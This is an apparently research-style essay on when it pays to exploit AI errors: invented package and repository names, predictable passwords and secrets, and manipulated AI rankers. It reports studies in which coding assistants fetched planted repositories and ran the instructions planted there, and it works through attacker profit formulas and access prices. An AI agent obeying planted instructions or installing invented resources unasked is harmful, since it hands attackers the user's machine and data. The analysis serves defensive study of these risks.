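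To measure the fraud, the researchers combined records of which computers belonged to the botnet, data on the instructions those computers received, and click records from a large advertising network. In December 2013 Microsoft tried to shut down the servers that directed the clicking, and the botnet's operators responded at once. The researchers checked whose traffic changed at those moments and found 54 "ad units", roughly equivalent to individual sellers of traffic, that got most of their clicks from ZeroAccess. From these they estimated that the whole botnet produced about a million false clicks a day and cost advertisers about $100,000 a day. They stress that this is a rough extrapolation. Because it describes the advertising market of 2013, it is no guide to the volume of false clicks today.

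Even so, the estimate shows how small payments add up. It comes to 10 cents per click, or about 5 cents per infected computer per day. The criminals received less than that because the search engine and the intermediaries took their shares first. If they kept even half of the publishers' 70 percent, a computer would have earned them as much within about ten days as selling access to it once, which brought 10 to 18 cents, and it would have kept earning after that.

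Advertising networks reduce this return in several ways. They can easily spot the simplest frauds, such as a script that clicks from one computer or a room full of people paid to click, which forces fraudsters to use large botnets and raises their fixed cost. Networks can also pay less for traffic that does not lead to sales, a method called smart-pricing. Pearce and colleagues illustrate it with two publishers that each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, of whom 10 buy something. If one publisher adds 100 false clicks, its rate of sales falls from 10 to 5 percent, and the network halves the price it pays that publisher per click. The publisher then gets half the price for twice as many clicks, so the fraud earns it nothing.

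This works without identifying individual false clicks, but it assumes that false clicks never lead to a sale. A second ZeroAccess program got around that by waiting until the computer's owner searched for something and clicked on a result, then sending the owner to a related advertisement. The visitor was a real person interested in the subject, and some such visitors buy. Intermediaries who took part in the fraud also mixed false clicks with genuine traffic from small publishers, so that the average looked acceptable.

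Delaying payment reduces the return further if the network cancels the earnings of publishers it catches. Suppose a network holds each day's earnings for 30 days and has a 2 percent chance of detecting the fraud on any day. The chance of going undetected for those 30 days is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent, so $100 of false clicks is worth about $55 on average. If the network paid immediately, the fraudster would keep the full $100 and could start again under another name after being caught.

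### What carries over to AI errors

A spammer chooses how many emails to send, so if only one in 12.4 million recipients buys, the spammer can send another 100 million. An attacker who relies on an AI error has to wait for people to ask the right question. With the 2,000 relevant requests a day from the earlier example and a response rate like that of pharmacy spam, the first success would take about 17 years. Spam therefore gives no reason to think that a one-in-a-million chance is enough to make attacking an AI error worthwhile.

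On the other hand, the chance of success per person should be much higher than with spam. Filters remove most spam, and the people who receive the rest did not ask for it. A developer who receives an invented package name has just asked for code and probably intends to run it. The closest comparison in the Storm study is with people who had already reached the malware sites, and one in 12 of them ran the program. The comparison is loose because those visitors had responded to a suspicious email, while the developer has less reason to be suspicious.

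Spam also earns most of its money sooner than a package published under a name the model invented. Most visits to Storm's pharmacy came within a day of the email, although 10 percent came between a week and a month later. A spammer who loses the website after two days has usually collected most of the sales. Requests for an invented name continue for as long as people ask the question and the model repeats the error, so an attacker who loses the package halfway through its expected life loses about half the income.

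Herley and Florêncio's point about competition applies at an earlier stage here, because attackers who exploit invented names compete to register them first, whereas phishers compete for victims. In the earlier example, a name that the model gives in 5 percent of its answers brings in $3,000 before the search cost of $1,160. Two attackers with equal chances of getting the name can therefore each expect a profit on average, but three cannot. If the search cost fell to $116, as many as 25 could. With that many competing, each attacker would expect no more profit than before, but somebody would be much more likely to register the name.

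Getting paid is just as hard for an attacker who exploits a package name. The name costs even less than the domains and hosting that spammers could easily replace, but an attacker who uses it to steal passwords still needs a way to move the money. An attacker who can use the computer itself is better placed, as the operators of Storm and ZeroAccess were when they used the machines they infected.

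Click fraud is the best guide to errors that affect AI agents. An agent that installs a package or approves a small refund without asking anyone resembles an advertising network's computers, because an attacker can exploit it many times without persuading a person. If the agent pays out money, its owner can delay payment and compare results across many cases, as advertising networks do. A package registry can do neither, because it doesn't pay the attacker, and it can count downloads but can't see what a package does after someone installs it.

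## How repeatable must an error be across users and models?

An attacker who has registered an invented package name earns nothing until a model gives that exact name to somebody else. When researchers report that an error recurs, they may mean any of five things:

1. Same prompt, run again: the model repeats the error when it receives identical text.
2. Different wordings: the error survives when people ask for the same thing in their own words.
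3. Different users and tools: it appears in the various products built on the model, each with its own instructions, settings and access to the web.
4. Different models: models from other companies make the same error.
5. Successive versions: the error outlasts the model's next update.

An attacker can easily check whether a model gives the same answer when the same prompt is repeated. But victims write their own prompts, use their own tools and may use a different model, so repetition on one prompt is weak evidence that they will see the same name.

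### Why the overall error rate misleads

Since published error rates count every invented name, an attacker has to scale them down to get the rate for one particular name:

hit rate for a name = overall error rate × that name's share of the errors

The share depends on concentration, which is how much a model's errors repeat a few outputs instead of spreading over many. Suppose that in the earlier example, with 2,000 relevant requests a day for 30 days and an average income of $1 per hit, two models each invent a package in 5 percent of their answers. One always invents the same name, and the other spreads its inventions evenly over 1,000 names.

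| | One name | 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Hit rate for each name | 5% | 0.005% |
| Hits for each name in 30 days | 3,000 | 3 |
| Income from registering one name | $3,000 | $3 |

The two models would get the same score in a study of error rates. But an attacker who spent $1,160 on the search and registered one name would make $1,840 from the first model and lose $1,157 on the second.

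A model's errors can also vary while its error rate stays the same. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied invented names for skills, which are small bundles of written instructions that an AI agent downloads to learn a task. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 had little effect on how often models invented a skill, but it changed which names they invented. One model gave four different invented names for the same skill at different temperatures.

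### The same prompt, run again

The baseline for 2024 comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who had 16 models generate 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 440,445 of them (19.7 percent) did not exist. The average rate was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open models, which anyone can download and run. Only about 7 percent of the answers contained an install command. The researchers got most of the names by asking the model which packages the code or the task required, so a developer who didn't ask might never see some of them.

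The models invented 205,474 different package names, so each appeared only about twice on average. But some names recurred reliably. The team reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. In 43 percent of cases the same name came back in all ten runs, and in 39 percent it never came back. An attacker can therefore rule out most of the names that don't recur by repeating each prompt a few times.

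The team retested only prompts that had already produced an invention, so the 43 percent is not a hit rate. The figure also comes from models that are now several generations old.

In a similar test in 2026, Yuan and colleagues ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven models and agents. For each prompt that led to invented skills, they counted how often the most frequent invention appeared. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs, and in all ten for 53 percent of these prompts. With the open models, the average was only 1.5 to 2. The minimum possible count is 1, so an average of 1.5 means there was very little repetition.

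The number of names an attacker must register depends on which systems they target. Yuan and colleagues calculate that registering 50 names would have caught 96 percent of the invented skills that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended in this experiment. For all seven systems together, even 500 names would have caught only 57 percent. Both figures overstate what an attacker could expect to catch, because they come from the same 500 prompts run ten times, and real users would ask many questions that the attacker had not tested.

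### Different wordings

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., 2026) examines invented addresses for code repositories and how much the user's wording matters. GitHub identifies a repository by its owner and its name, but people usually remember only the name. When they ask a coding assistant to clone a repository (download a copy of it), the model has to supply the owner. If it invents an owner and that account name is free, an attacker can register it and put a repository there. The paper calls this attack "HalluSquatting".

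They first asked six models the question directly, 100 times for each of 15 repositories. The models gave the wrong owner 92.4 percent of the time for the ten repositories created in 2025, but only 0.9 percent of the time for five famous ones created between 2013 and 2018. This is probably because the old repositories were in the models' training data and most of the recent ones were not. An attacker would therefore look for repositories that are new and popular.

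An attacker could not have used most of the wrong answers, because they named an existing account or gave a placeholder such as "username". Only 27 percent of the answers about recent repositories contained an owner name that an attacker could have registered.

How often a model repeated the same answer varied widely. In 26 of the 60 combinations of model and recent repository, a single answer made up more than half of the responses, and in 12 it made up at least 90 percent. Another combination produced 91 different answers. For five of the ten recent repositories, an attacker could register the most common answer across the six models, which made up 23 to 35 percent of the responses. That is more than ten times the 1.9 percent break-even rate in the earlier example. Some of these answers were also predictable from the repository's name, so an attacker might not need to search for them.

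The team then varied the wording inside Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that can search the web. The figures below cover five repositories, with 100 runs for each combination of wording and model:

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clone X" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
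| "Print a shell command to clone X" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

Wording mattered mainly because it affected whether the model searched the web first. Across the wording tests, 93 percent of answers were correct when the model had searched, and 99 percent were wrong when it had not. The two models also responded differently to the same words, so no phrasing was safe with both. An attacker who tested only one wording could misjudge the hit rate by a factor of eight.

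These rates count every wrong owner, so they don't show whether the wrong answer stayed the same when the wording changed. The team checked this for one repository and found that the same invented owner was the most common answer from five of the six models asked directly for a command, and from four of the seven models told to clone the repository in Cursor CLI.

### Different users and tools

The same model can also behave differently in different products. Gemini 2.5 Flash always named the wrong owner for recent repositories when the researchers questioned it directly. In Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, it was wrong in 82 percent of the runs where it named a repository. Four other models, from Google and OpenAI, were wrong in only 1.5 to 8 percent of their runs in Cursor CLI, because they usually searched first. A hit rate measured on the model alone can therefore be far higher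 than the rate in a product that looks things up.

Spira and colleagues also tested whether real assistants would fetch a planted repository and act on it. They registered one invented owner name and published a harmless copy of the genuine project under it. On their own machines, they then added instructions telling the assistant to run a script or send out the user's conversation. They tested six coding assistants in eight series of 20 trials.

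The assistants fetched the planted repository in 89 of the 160 trials and carried out the instructions in 55 of those 89. In the profit formula, the hit rate was therefore about 56 percent and the success rate about 62 percent, where success means that the instructions ran, not that anybody made money. Both steps worked in 20 to 65 percent of trials, depending on the assistant and the type of instruction. Some assistants acted only after the user asked a follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

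These samples are small, so seven fetches in 20 trials, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 18 to 57 percent. All the trials also used a single repository whose owner the models were known to get wrong, so the totals do not apply to clone requests in general.

The rates were even higher for skills. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials (91 percent), it chose an unregistered name. Sometimes it dropped a word from the skill's name, and sometimes it turned the skill's catalogue title into an identifier that did not exist. The researchers chose these skills to demonstrate the two faults, so the 91 percent is not an estimate for skills in general.

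For one popular skill, OpenClaw produced the same unregistered name in 38 of 40 trials with four different models. Spira and colleagues trace this to the installation guide that the assistant loads with every request, which repeats one word of the skill's name so often that the models treat it as filler and drop it. An error that comes from a tool's instructions can therefore recur across models that have little else in common. In the final tests, they ran ten series of ten trials on three personal assistants, and between 40 and 100 percent of the trials ended with the assistant carrying out the planted instructions.

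All these figures come from researchers' prompts. Package registries may already hold a more direct measure of repetition among real users. The blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) points out that a registry's log of "not found" errors could show which non-existent packages developers try to install. Such a log would combine the number of requests, the hit rate and users' willingness to install in one figure. Attackers do not normally have access to it, so they have to estimate these quantities from test prompts.

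### Different models

Churilov repeated the 2024 package experiment in April 2026. He put the same questions once each to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. The error rates given earlier, 3.63 to 5.02 percent of package mentions, come from the corrected version of November 2026. The lowest rate is almost the same as the best model's 3.59 percent in 2024. Open models did much worse than commercial ones in 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new experiment, did not.

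To compare the names, Churilov divided the number that two models both invented by the number that at least one of them invented. The result is 0 if they share no names and 1 if they share all of them. The average across the ten pairs was 0.219. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, 0.342, with 344 shared names out of 1,005. The two Claude models had an overlap of only 0.176, so having the same developer did not make their invented names more alike.

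The five models all invented the same 104 names. These are less than 5 percent of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or 42 percent. Each appeared about 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for the other names. These counts qualify the 2024 finding that 81 percent of names came from only one model, because such names also tend to be rare. Part of the pattern is automatic, since a name that models produce often has more chances to appear in all five sets of answers.

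Earlier versions of the paper reported 127 universal names. The change to 104 shows how easily a count of inventions can go wrong. When Churilov went back to his stored data, he found that the original list should have contained 139 names. He then removed 35:

- 26 were correct import statements. In Python, the name a program uses for a package can differ from the name a developer installs (a programmer installs Pillow but writes "import PIL"), and the earlier method had counted such code as wrong.
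- Five belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them. The earlier versions had relied on package lists from 2025, which missed newer packages.
- Three had an unclear history, such as a removed malicious package with no creation date.
- One was a mistake in extracting names from the text.

An attacker could not register all of the remaining 104. On npm, the JavaScript registry, an organisation can own a prefix that nobody else can publish under. Four of the 16 npm names use a prefix owned by the Ember project. These four account for 148 of the 209 mentions of universal npm names, so an outsider cannot exploit the errors that the models repeated most on npm.

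PyPI, the Python registry, prohibits some names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name. Its security team told Churilov that 41 of the names on his original list were open to registration, but did not say which. So at most 53 of the 104 names are available (12 on npm and up to 41 on PyPI), and possibly fewer, because some of the 41 may be among the names he later removed.

Just over half of the universal names are one character away from a real package name, and these account for 58 percent of the mentions. In the 2024 study, only 13 percent of invented Python names were within two characters of a real one. Invented names that models share therefore seem more likely to closely resemble real ones than invented names in general. The comparison is imperfect because PyPI now has more packages, so fewer names are far from a real one.

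A study of smaller models gives some idea of what happens when a user switches models after a failure. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a coding assistant that passed a request to a larger model of the same family when the first model kept suggesting suspicious packages. The larger model also failed on 71 of 85 such requests (84 percent). However, Raj and Sahu counted any suspicious package as a failure, not only the one the first model had named, and they had written about a third of their 300 prompts specifically to provoke invented package names.

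Models agree much more often when they choose among a few answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, far lower than *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found between models from different companies. An attacker who exploits a wrong verdict can therefore expect more models to share the error than one who registers a name that a model invented.

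### Successive versions

Models may have invented different names in 2026 than in 2024, even though their error rates were similar. The best evidence on how a model's most common invented name changes between versions comes from asking models to write fiction. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) sent each of nine Claude versions 30 prompts asking for a biography of an imaginary expert. One woman's name appeared in 66 percent of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in 6 percent of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

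The decline was uneven, with the name falling to 6 percent in one version released in September 2025 and returning to 30 percent in another two months later. It had replaced an earlier favourite. Gemini and GPT models also had favourites, and one Gemini model used the same name in 93 percent of its answers. Brzozowski and Chung think Anthropic suppressed Claude's favourite name on purpose. With only 30 prompts per version, 6 percent is two answers, so small differences mean little. The pattern may also differ for package names, because model developers have other reasons to correct them. Still, the results show that an invention a model repeats very often can largely disappear within a year.

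Further training does not always remove an invention and may even reinforce it. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), models' scores on their own made-up answers generally rose after they had produced those answers during training. In one run, the overall score rose from 65 to about 75. Scores also rose for answers the model had not yet made up, so memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. An attacker cannot tell in advance whether an update will remove a name, so they have to test the name again afterwards.

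### Spreading the search over many names

The break-even rate of 1.9 percent charged the whole cost of the search to one name. If the attacker registers k names, and each has the same number of relevant requests, the formula becomes:

break-even hit rate per name = F / (k × n × T × a × g)

Suppose the $1,160 search finds 100 names, registration is free, and the other figures stay the same. The attacker still needs 1,160 hits in total, but only 11.6 per name, a hit rate of about 0.02 percent across each name's 60,000 requests.

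| Names sharing the search | Break-even hit rate per name |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.19% |
| 100 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% |

A few common names can make up for many that nobody ever requests, which fits the lopsided distribution that Churilov found.

Free registration therefore removes much of the protection that scattered errors seem to offer. An attacker could ask the earlier model, which spreads its inventions evenly over 1,000 names, the relevant question 20,000 times for about $116, at Churilov's average of 0.6 cents per answer. This would produce about 1,000 inventions, including some 630 different names. Registering all 630 would bring in about $1,900 over 30 days, even though each name earns only $3.

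This changes if each additional name costs something. An attacker may have to write convincing documentation or open new accounts to avoid attention, and a phantom domain always costs a fee. If r is the cost of adding one name, the name is worth registering only if:

hit rate > r / (n × T × a × g)

At $5 per name, the minimum hit rate is about 0.008 percent. The names in the scattered example have a hit rate of 0.005 percent, so each would lose the attacker $2, and registering more would increase the loss. Concentration therefore matters most when names are expensive to add.

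Churilov's results allow a rough check with names that models actually invented. If each of the 2,699 mentions came from a separate answer, the average universal name appeared in 0.013 percent of all answers. If an attacker could register 53 such names, together they would appear in about 0.7 percent of answers. The attacker would then recover $1,160 in 30 days if developers asked the five models a total of about 5,600 programming questions a day, which is far fewer than popular coding models receive.

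This suggests that the cost of the search does not protect developers, but it does not prove that the attack would be profitable, because the success rate of one in five and the gain of $5 are assumptions. The real hit rates could also be much higher or lower, because Churilov's questions cover a wide range of subjects about equally, whereas developers ask about some far more than others.

Repeatability therefore has no fixed minimum. An attacker with one name and 2,000 relevant requests a day needs the model to repeat that name in about one answer in 50. With 100 free names, each needs to appear in only about one answer in 5,000. However often the model is wrong, the names must still recur, because an attacker can register only those that came up in the search and earns money only if they come up again for somebody else.

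## Which errors give an attacker something to steal or sell?

The profit formula represents everything that happens after a successful attack as one number, the net gain. An attacker with a stranger's password, or with code running on a stranger's computer, has access but no money yet. Herley points out that access is enough for someone who only wants to deface a website or embarrass a celebrity, but a thief still has to turn it into cash.

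Herley gives the example of the journalist Matt Honan. After several hours' work, attackers got into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account. Herley disagrees, and thinks anyone who tried to make money from what the attackers had would probably have been disappointed.

### Why access is not yet money

Bank passwords look like the exception, but because banks can reverse most transfers, a thief's income depends on the supply of money mules:

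income = min(accounts opened, transfers the mules can make) × money per transfer

"Min" means the smaller of the two numbers. With ten mules who manage two transfers each, a thief can empty 20 accounts, so having 600 passwords instead of 60 adds nothing. The profit formula would include all 600, because it gives every success the same value. If an attack ends in bank transfers, an AI error that yields more victims is worth more only while the thief has mules available to make the transfers.

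An infected home computer is not much more useful to an attacker. Stealing money with the bank passwords on it still requires mules, who are scarce, and Herley considers most other passwords worthless. The computer can send spam, but a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. It can also host harmful web pages, but those just infect more computers, which the attacker must then find a way to make money from. This helps explain why such machines sold for only 10 to 18 cents each.

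Those figures are more than a decade old, and ransomware has since grown into a much larger business. It avoids much of the mule problem because the victim sends the money, usually in a cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. FinCEN (2025), the financial crime unit of the US Treasury, counted more than $2.1 billion in ransom payments from 2022 through 2024, compared with about $2.4 billion over the previous nine years.

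Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay. The blockchain research company Chainalysis found that only 28 percent paid in 2025, the lowest share it has recorded, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

### What criminals pay for access

Hackers known as initial access brokers break into company networks and sell the access. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025 and about $820 million in ransoms, so the brokers received less than two cents for every dollar of ransom. The comparison is rough, because brokers have other customers and Chainalysis counts only the payments it can trace. But it suggests that most of the money goes to the people who turn access into a ransom.

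A court case gives one actual sale price. The Justice Department says a broker sold an undercover officer access to the networks of at least 50 companies in May 2023. The Record's *Jordanian initial access broker pleads guilty to helping target 50 companies* puts the price at $5,000, or about $100 per company. The FBI also linked the broker's internet address to a ransomware attack that cost an American manufacturer about $50 million. That was the victim's loss, and the attackers may have earned far less or nothing.

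Other prices come from companies that monitor criminal forums:

| Access for sale | Price | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Home computer, in batches of a thousand | $0.10 to $0.18 each | 2011 |
| Company network, in a batch of 50 | about $100 each | 2023 |
| Company network, 39 percent of offers on three forums | $500 to $1,000 | late 2024 |
| Company network, average on the forum RAMP | almost $6,400 | late 2025 |
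| Company network, average reported by Darkweb IQ | $439 | 2026 |

Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention company that Chainalysis cites, found that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023, and it blames an oversupply of cheap access that buyers can do little with. The security company Rapid7 seems to have found the opposite. It put the average asking price at just over $2,700 in late 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*) and at $113,275 a year later (Rapid7, *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing*, 2026).

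However, Rapid7 had added two forums to its sample, and one of them had far higher asking prices than the rest. The average rose sixfold on one of the forums already in the sample and halved on another. Sellers can also ask for more than anyone will pay. The $439 figure is therefore probably the better guide to what ordinary access is worth, and it is still about 3,000 times the price of an infected home computer.

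### Packages and login pages

An invented package name can lead an attacker to more valuable machines, because the people who install packages write software, often for an employer. A developer's computer may hold keys, which are passwords that let one program use another, such as a company's cloud storage. It may also hold the login details needed to publish new versions of a package that other people use. The attacker could use those details to publish a harmful update, which would reach everyone who installs it before anyone notices.

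Most developers do not maintain anything so popular, and ordinary keys are plentiful. According to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, the security company GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million secrets, such as keys and passwords, leaked in public code on GitHub in 2025, up from about 21 million in 2024. Code changes written with AI assistants were twice as likely to contain one. An attacker who would accept any working key can search that public code without registering a package. A package is worth registering only if it reaches keys that their owners have kept private.

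Coding agents can hold the same credentials as the developers they work for, and they often act on invented resources without asking anyone. An attacker may therefore gain more from a package that an agent installs on a company's server than from the same package on a student's laptop.

A fake login page at a phantom domain yields only what the visitor types. If the page imitates a bank, the attacker needs money mules to move what is stolen, and if it imitates a shop or a social network, the password may be worth nothing. Work logins are easier to sell. In Rapid7's data, three common methods of remote access to employers' computers made up 45 percent of the access for sale. A model that invents an address for a company's remote login page therefore gives an attacker a way to steal logins that already have a market, even if far fewer people ask for that page than for a popular shop's.

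### Flaws that models write into software

When a model writes the same flaw into many programs, an attacker can search for those programs and exploit them without any further mistake by their owners. An attacker who exploits a name the model invented has to wait for victims to use it.

Kordonsky and colleagues tested whether an outsider could predict such flaws without seeing a program's code. They had six models write web applications and scanned the applications with two tools. They used the warnings to build a table for each model, linking visible features, such as a login form or a file upload, to the weaknesses that tended to accompany them. They then used only visible features to predict the weaknesses in applications that had not contributed to the tables.

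At least one prediction matched a scanner's warning in 60 to 88 percent of the new applications, depending on the model and the scanner. In a comparison with an equal number of random guesses, the table had a match in about 70 percent of applications and the guesses in 10 to 20 percent. The predictions remained useful for kinds of application that the team had left out when building the table, which suggests that the models' coding habits carry over from, say, online shops to blogs.

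A prediction that matches a scanner's warning may not give an attacker a way to break in. Even for the model with the most accurate table, only 54 percent of the predictions matched a warning, and warnings can be wrong. The team checked a sample by hand and judged that 82 percent of one scanner's warnings and 74 percent of the other's pointed to insecure code.

Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) is much less encouraging for an attacker. The company had various models write 20,656 applications. A researcher then examined a few dozen of the most serious scanner warnings and found that only a handful were real vulnerabilities. The two studies used different applications and possibly different standards, since code can follow an insecure pattern without being exploitable. Still, the 60 to 88 percent figure is better treated as an upper limit on the hit rate than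 as an estimate.

Invicti found one error that repeats exactly. Many web applications give each user a signed token that states who they are and whether they are an administrator. The application trusts the token because only someone who knows a secret value can sign it. Models often set this value to an obvious placeholder, and each model tends to reuse particular ones. One placeholder appeared in 1,182 of the applications Invicti examined, or 5.7 percent. Someone who knows an application's secret can create a token that makes them an administrator.

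This error is more useful to an attacker than a general tendency to write insecure code, because one known value may work on many applications. A scan of 10,000 similar applications would find it in about 570. The real number is probably lower, because the applications Invicti studied were not in use, an owner may replace the placeholder before going live, and the count includes every place the value appeared, not only where it signed tokens. Invicti sells a scanner that looks for these secrets, so it has a reason to stress the problem, though it also reported, against its commercial interest, that classic flaws were rarer than it had expected.

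### Passwords that models repeat

Models also write passwords that an attacker can predict. A language model chooses each character because it is likely to follow the ones before, instead of drawing it from a random number generator, as a safe password requires. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. Irregular got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times.

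Security specialists measure a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of tries needed to guess it. Irregular estimated from the pattern of characters that these passwords had about 27 bits, or 134 million guesses, compared with 98 bits for random ones of the same length. It used a different method to estimate that a password from GPT-5.2 had about 20 bits, or a million guesses.

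These numbers matter to an attacker who has stolen a company's file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses on their own computer. They matter much less at a login page that locks after a few wrong attempts, where the attacker's chances depend on how often the most likely password comes up. For Claude in this test, that was 36 percent of the time.

Models differ greatly in how often they repeat passwords. GitGuardian asked 40 models for 200 passwords each. The GPT-5 models never repeated one, while only 35 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were distinct. GPT-5.2's passwords are therefore fairly safe against an attacker who gets three guesses, though weak against one who gets a million.

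Few people seem to use such passwords. GitGuardian also ran a statistical test on 34 million passwords in public GitHub code from November 2025 to March 2026. It classified 28,000 as AI-generated, fewer than one in a thousand, and concluded that the problem is not widespread. It attributed 7,951 of the 28,000 to Anthropic's models. Even if 36 percent of those were the same password, a single guess would open about one account in 12,000.

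That estimate covers only published passwords, which an attacker could simply have read. Private systems may contain more or fewer. Coding agents can also use a proper random number generator, depending on how the request is worded. In Irregular's tests, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used one when told to "generate" a password but not when told to "suggest" one. An attacker would do better to look for servers that an agent has set up than to try the same guess everywhere.

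### One rich victim in ten thousand

Victims differ enormously in value, even though each type of access described so far has a typical price. A few victims can be worth more to an attacker than all the rest together. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* considers attackers who spend effort on each victim. They reach far fewer people than a spammer, so they need victims of above-average value. They can find such victims only if a few people hold most of the value and the attackers can tell who those people are.

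According to the same paper, fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. An attacker who has to work on each victim individually would do best to ignore the other 98 percent.

Ransom payments are also unevenly distributed. FinCEN's total averages about $500,000 per incident, while Chainalysis found a median payment of $12,738 in 2024 and $59,565 in 2025. The two organisations counted different sets of cases, so the exact ratio means little, but an average that far above the median implies that a few large payments make up most of the money.

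To see what this does to the profit formula, take an attacker who normally earns 14 cents from each compromised machine. One machine in 10,000, however, belongs to somebody from whom the attacker can extract $50,000. The average net gain is then:

g = (9,999 × $0.14 + 1 × $50,000) / 10,000 ≈ $5.14

The single rich victim supplies $5 of the $5.14. The table below shows the effect on the break-even hit rate in the earlier example, with 2,000 relevant requests a day, a lifetime of 30 days, a success rate of one in five and a fixed cost of $1,160:

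| Gain from the one rich victim in 10,000 | Average net gain | Break-even hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| No rich victim | $0.14 | 69% |
| $10,000 | $1.14 | 8.5% |
| $50,000 | $5.14 | 1.9% |
| $500,000 | $50.14 | 0.2% |

At a hit rate of 5 percent, the attacker compromises 600 machines in 30 days and makes an average profit of $1,924. That average depends on finding at least one machine of the valuable kind among the 600, and the chance of that is only about 6 percent. In the other 94 percent of cases, the attacker collects $84 and ends up with a net loss of $1,076.

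An attacker with 100 such packages would compromise 60,000 machines, could expect about six rich victims, and would almost certainly find at least one. Large operations can therefore rely on rare victims, while somebody who tries the attack once will probably lose money and may conclude that it doesn't work.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can identify the rich victim at no cost. If searching each machine took $20 worth of a person's time, searching 10,000 machines would cost $200,000 and yield $50,000. The search is profitable only if it costs less than about $5 per machine.

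Software can search the machines for far less. The phishing tool that Heiding and colleagues built profiled a person and wrote an email for about 4 cents. At that price, searching 10,000 machines would cost $400. Reading the files on a computer is a different task and may not cost the same, but the search would be unprofitable only if the cost were more than a hundred times higher.

Sometimes the data worth stealing is already public. Red Access, an Israeli security company, said in Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with AI coding tools. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, which anyone who sorted through the items could find without breaking into anything. Employees who published internal tools without access controls are partly at fault, so not every such leak is a systematic AI error.

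An attacker can also earn more by choosing a less frequent error that rich victims are more likely to encounter. Questions that bring up a package name for corporate payment systems might be a tenth as common as those that bring up one for students' homework. If rich victims are 20 times as common among the people asking about payment systems, that package name would still earn the attacker about twice as much.

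### A reliable error with no payoff

Some errors occur extremely reliably but are worthless to a thief. For example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo but could be beaten by human amateurs.

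The attack worked by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a bot that ran on KataGo, without computer help during play. This is close to an induced error because the opponent has to steer the game towards such a position, but KataGo misjudges the position whoever creates it.

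The weakness also proved hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the losing positions, training it against a series of newly developed attackers, and building a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but the researchers trained new attackers that won between 78 and 91 percent of their games, mostly with variations on the same trick.

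The KataGo error is of little use to a criminal because people mostly use the program to practise and to analyse their own games, with no money at stake. An error that works nine times out of ten and survives attempts to fix it would be ideal if a win paid anything, but when the net gain is zero, even a 100 percent hit rate cannot recover the fixed cost.

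## When does it pay to exploit an AI that ranks, reviews or approves?

When an AI decides which product a customer buys, which paper a journal accepts or which refund a shop grants, a wrong decision is valuable in itself, unlike a win against KataGo. The person who gains is often a seller, author or customer rather than a criminal, which changes the profit calculation.

Making money is much easier, because a sale or refund arrives as ordinary income and needs no money mule. The gain may also recur, because a seller who rewords a product listing once can profit from every later sale. Legal risk is lower too, since rewording a listing is normally legal, unlike breaking into a computer. Finally, the exploiter often deals with only one system. A customer who wants a refund from one shop doesn't need other shops' models to make the same mistake.

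On the other hand, some decisions would have gone the exploiter's way anyway, so only the additional ones count. Sellers and authors also act under their own names and have something to lose. The formula becomes:

profit = n × T × u × g − F − q × L

Here u, the uplift, is the share of decisions that change in the exploiter's favour. It replaces the hit rate multiplied by the success rate. The probability of getting caught is q, and L is the resulting loss, such as a closed account or a damaged reputation.

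Some exploiters have to plant instructions for the AI, while others rely on a tendency it already has:

| What the AI repeatedly does | Who gains | Planted instructions? | Seen outside tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
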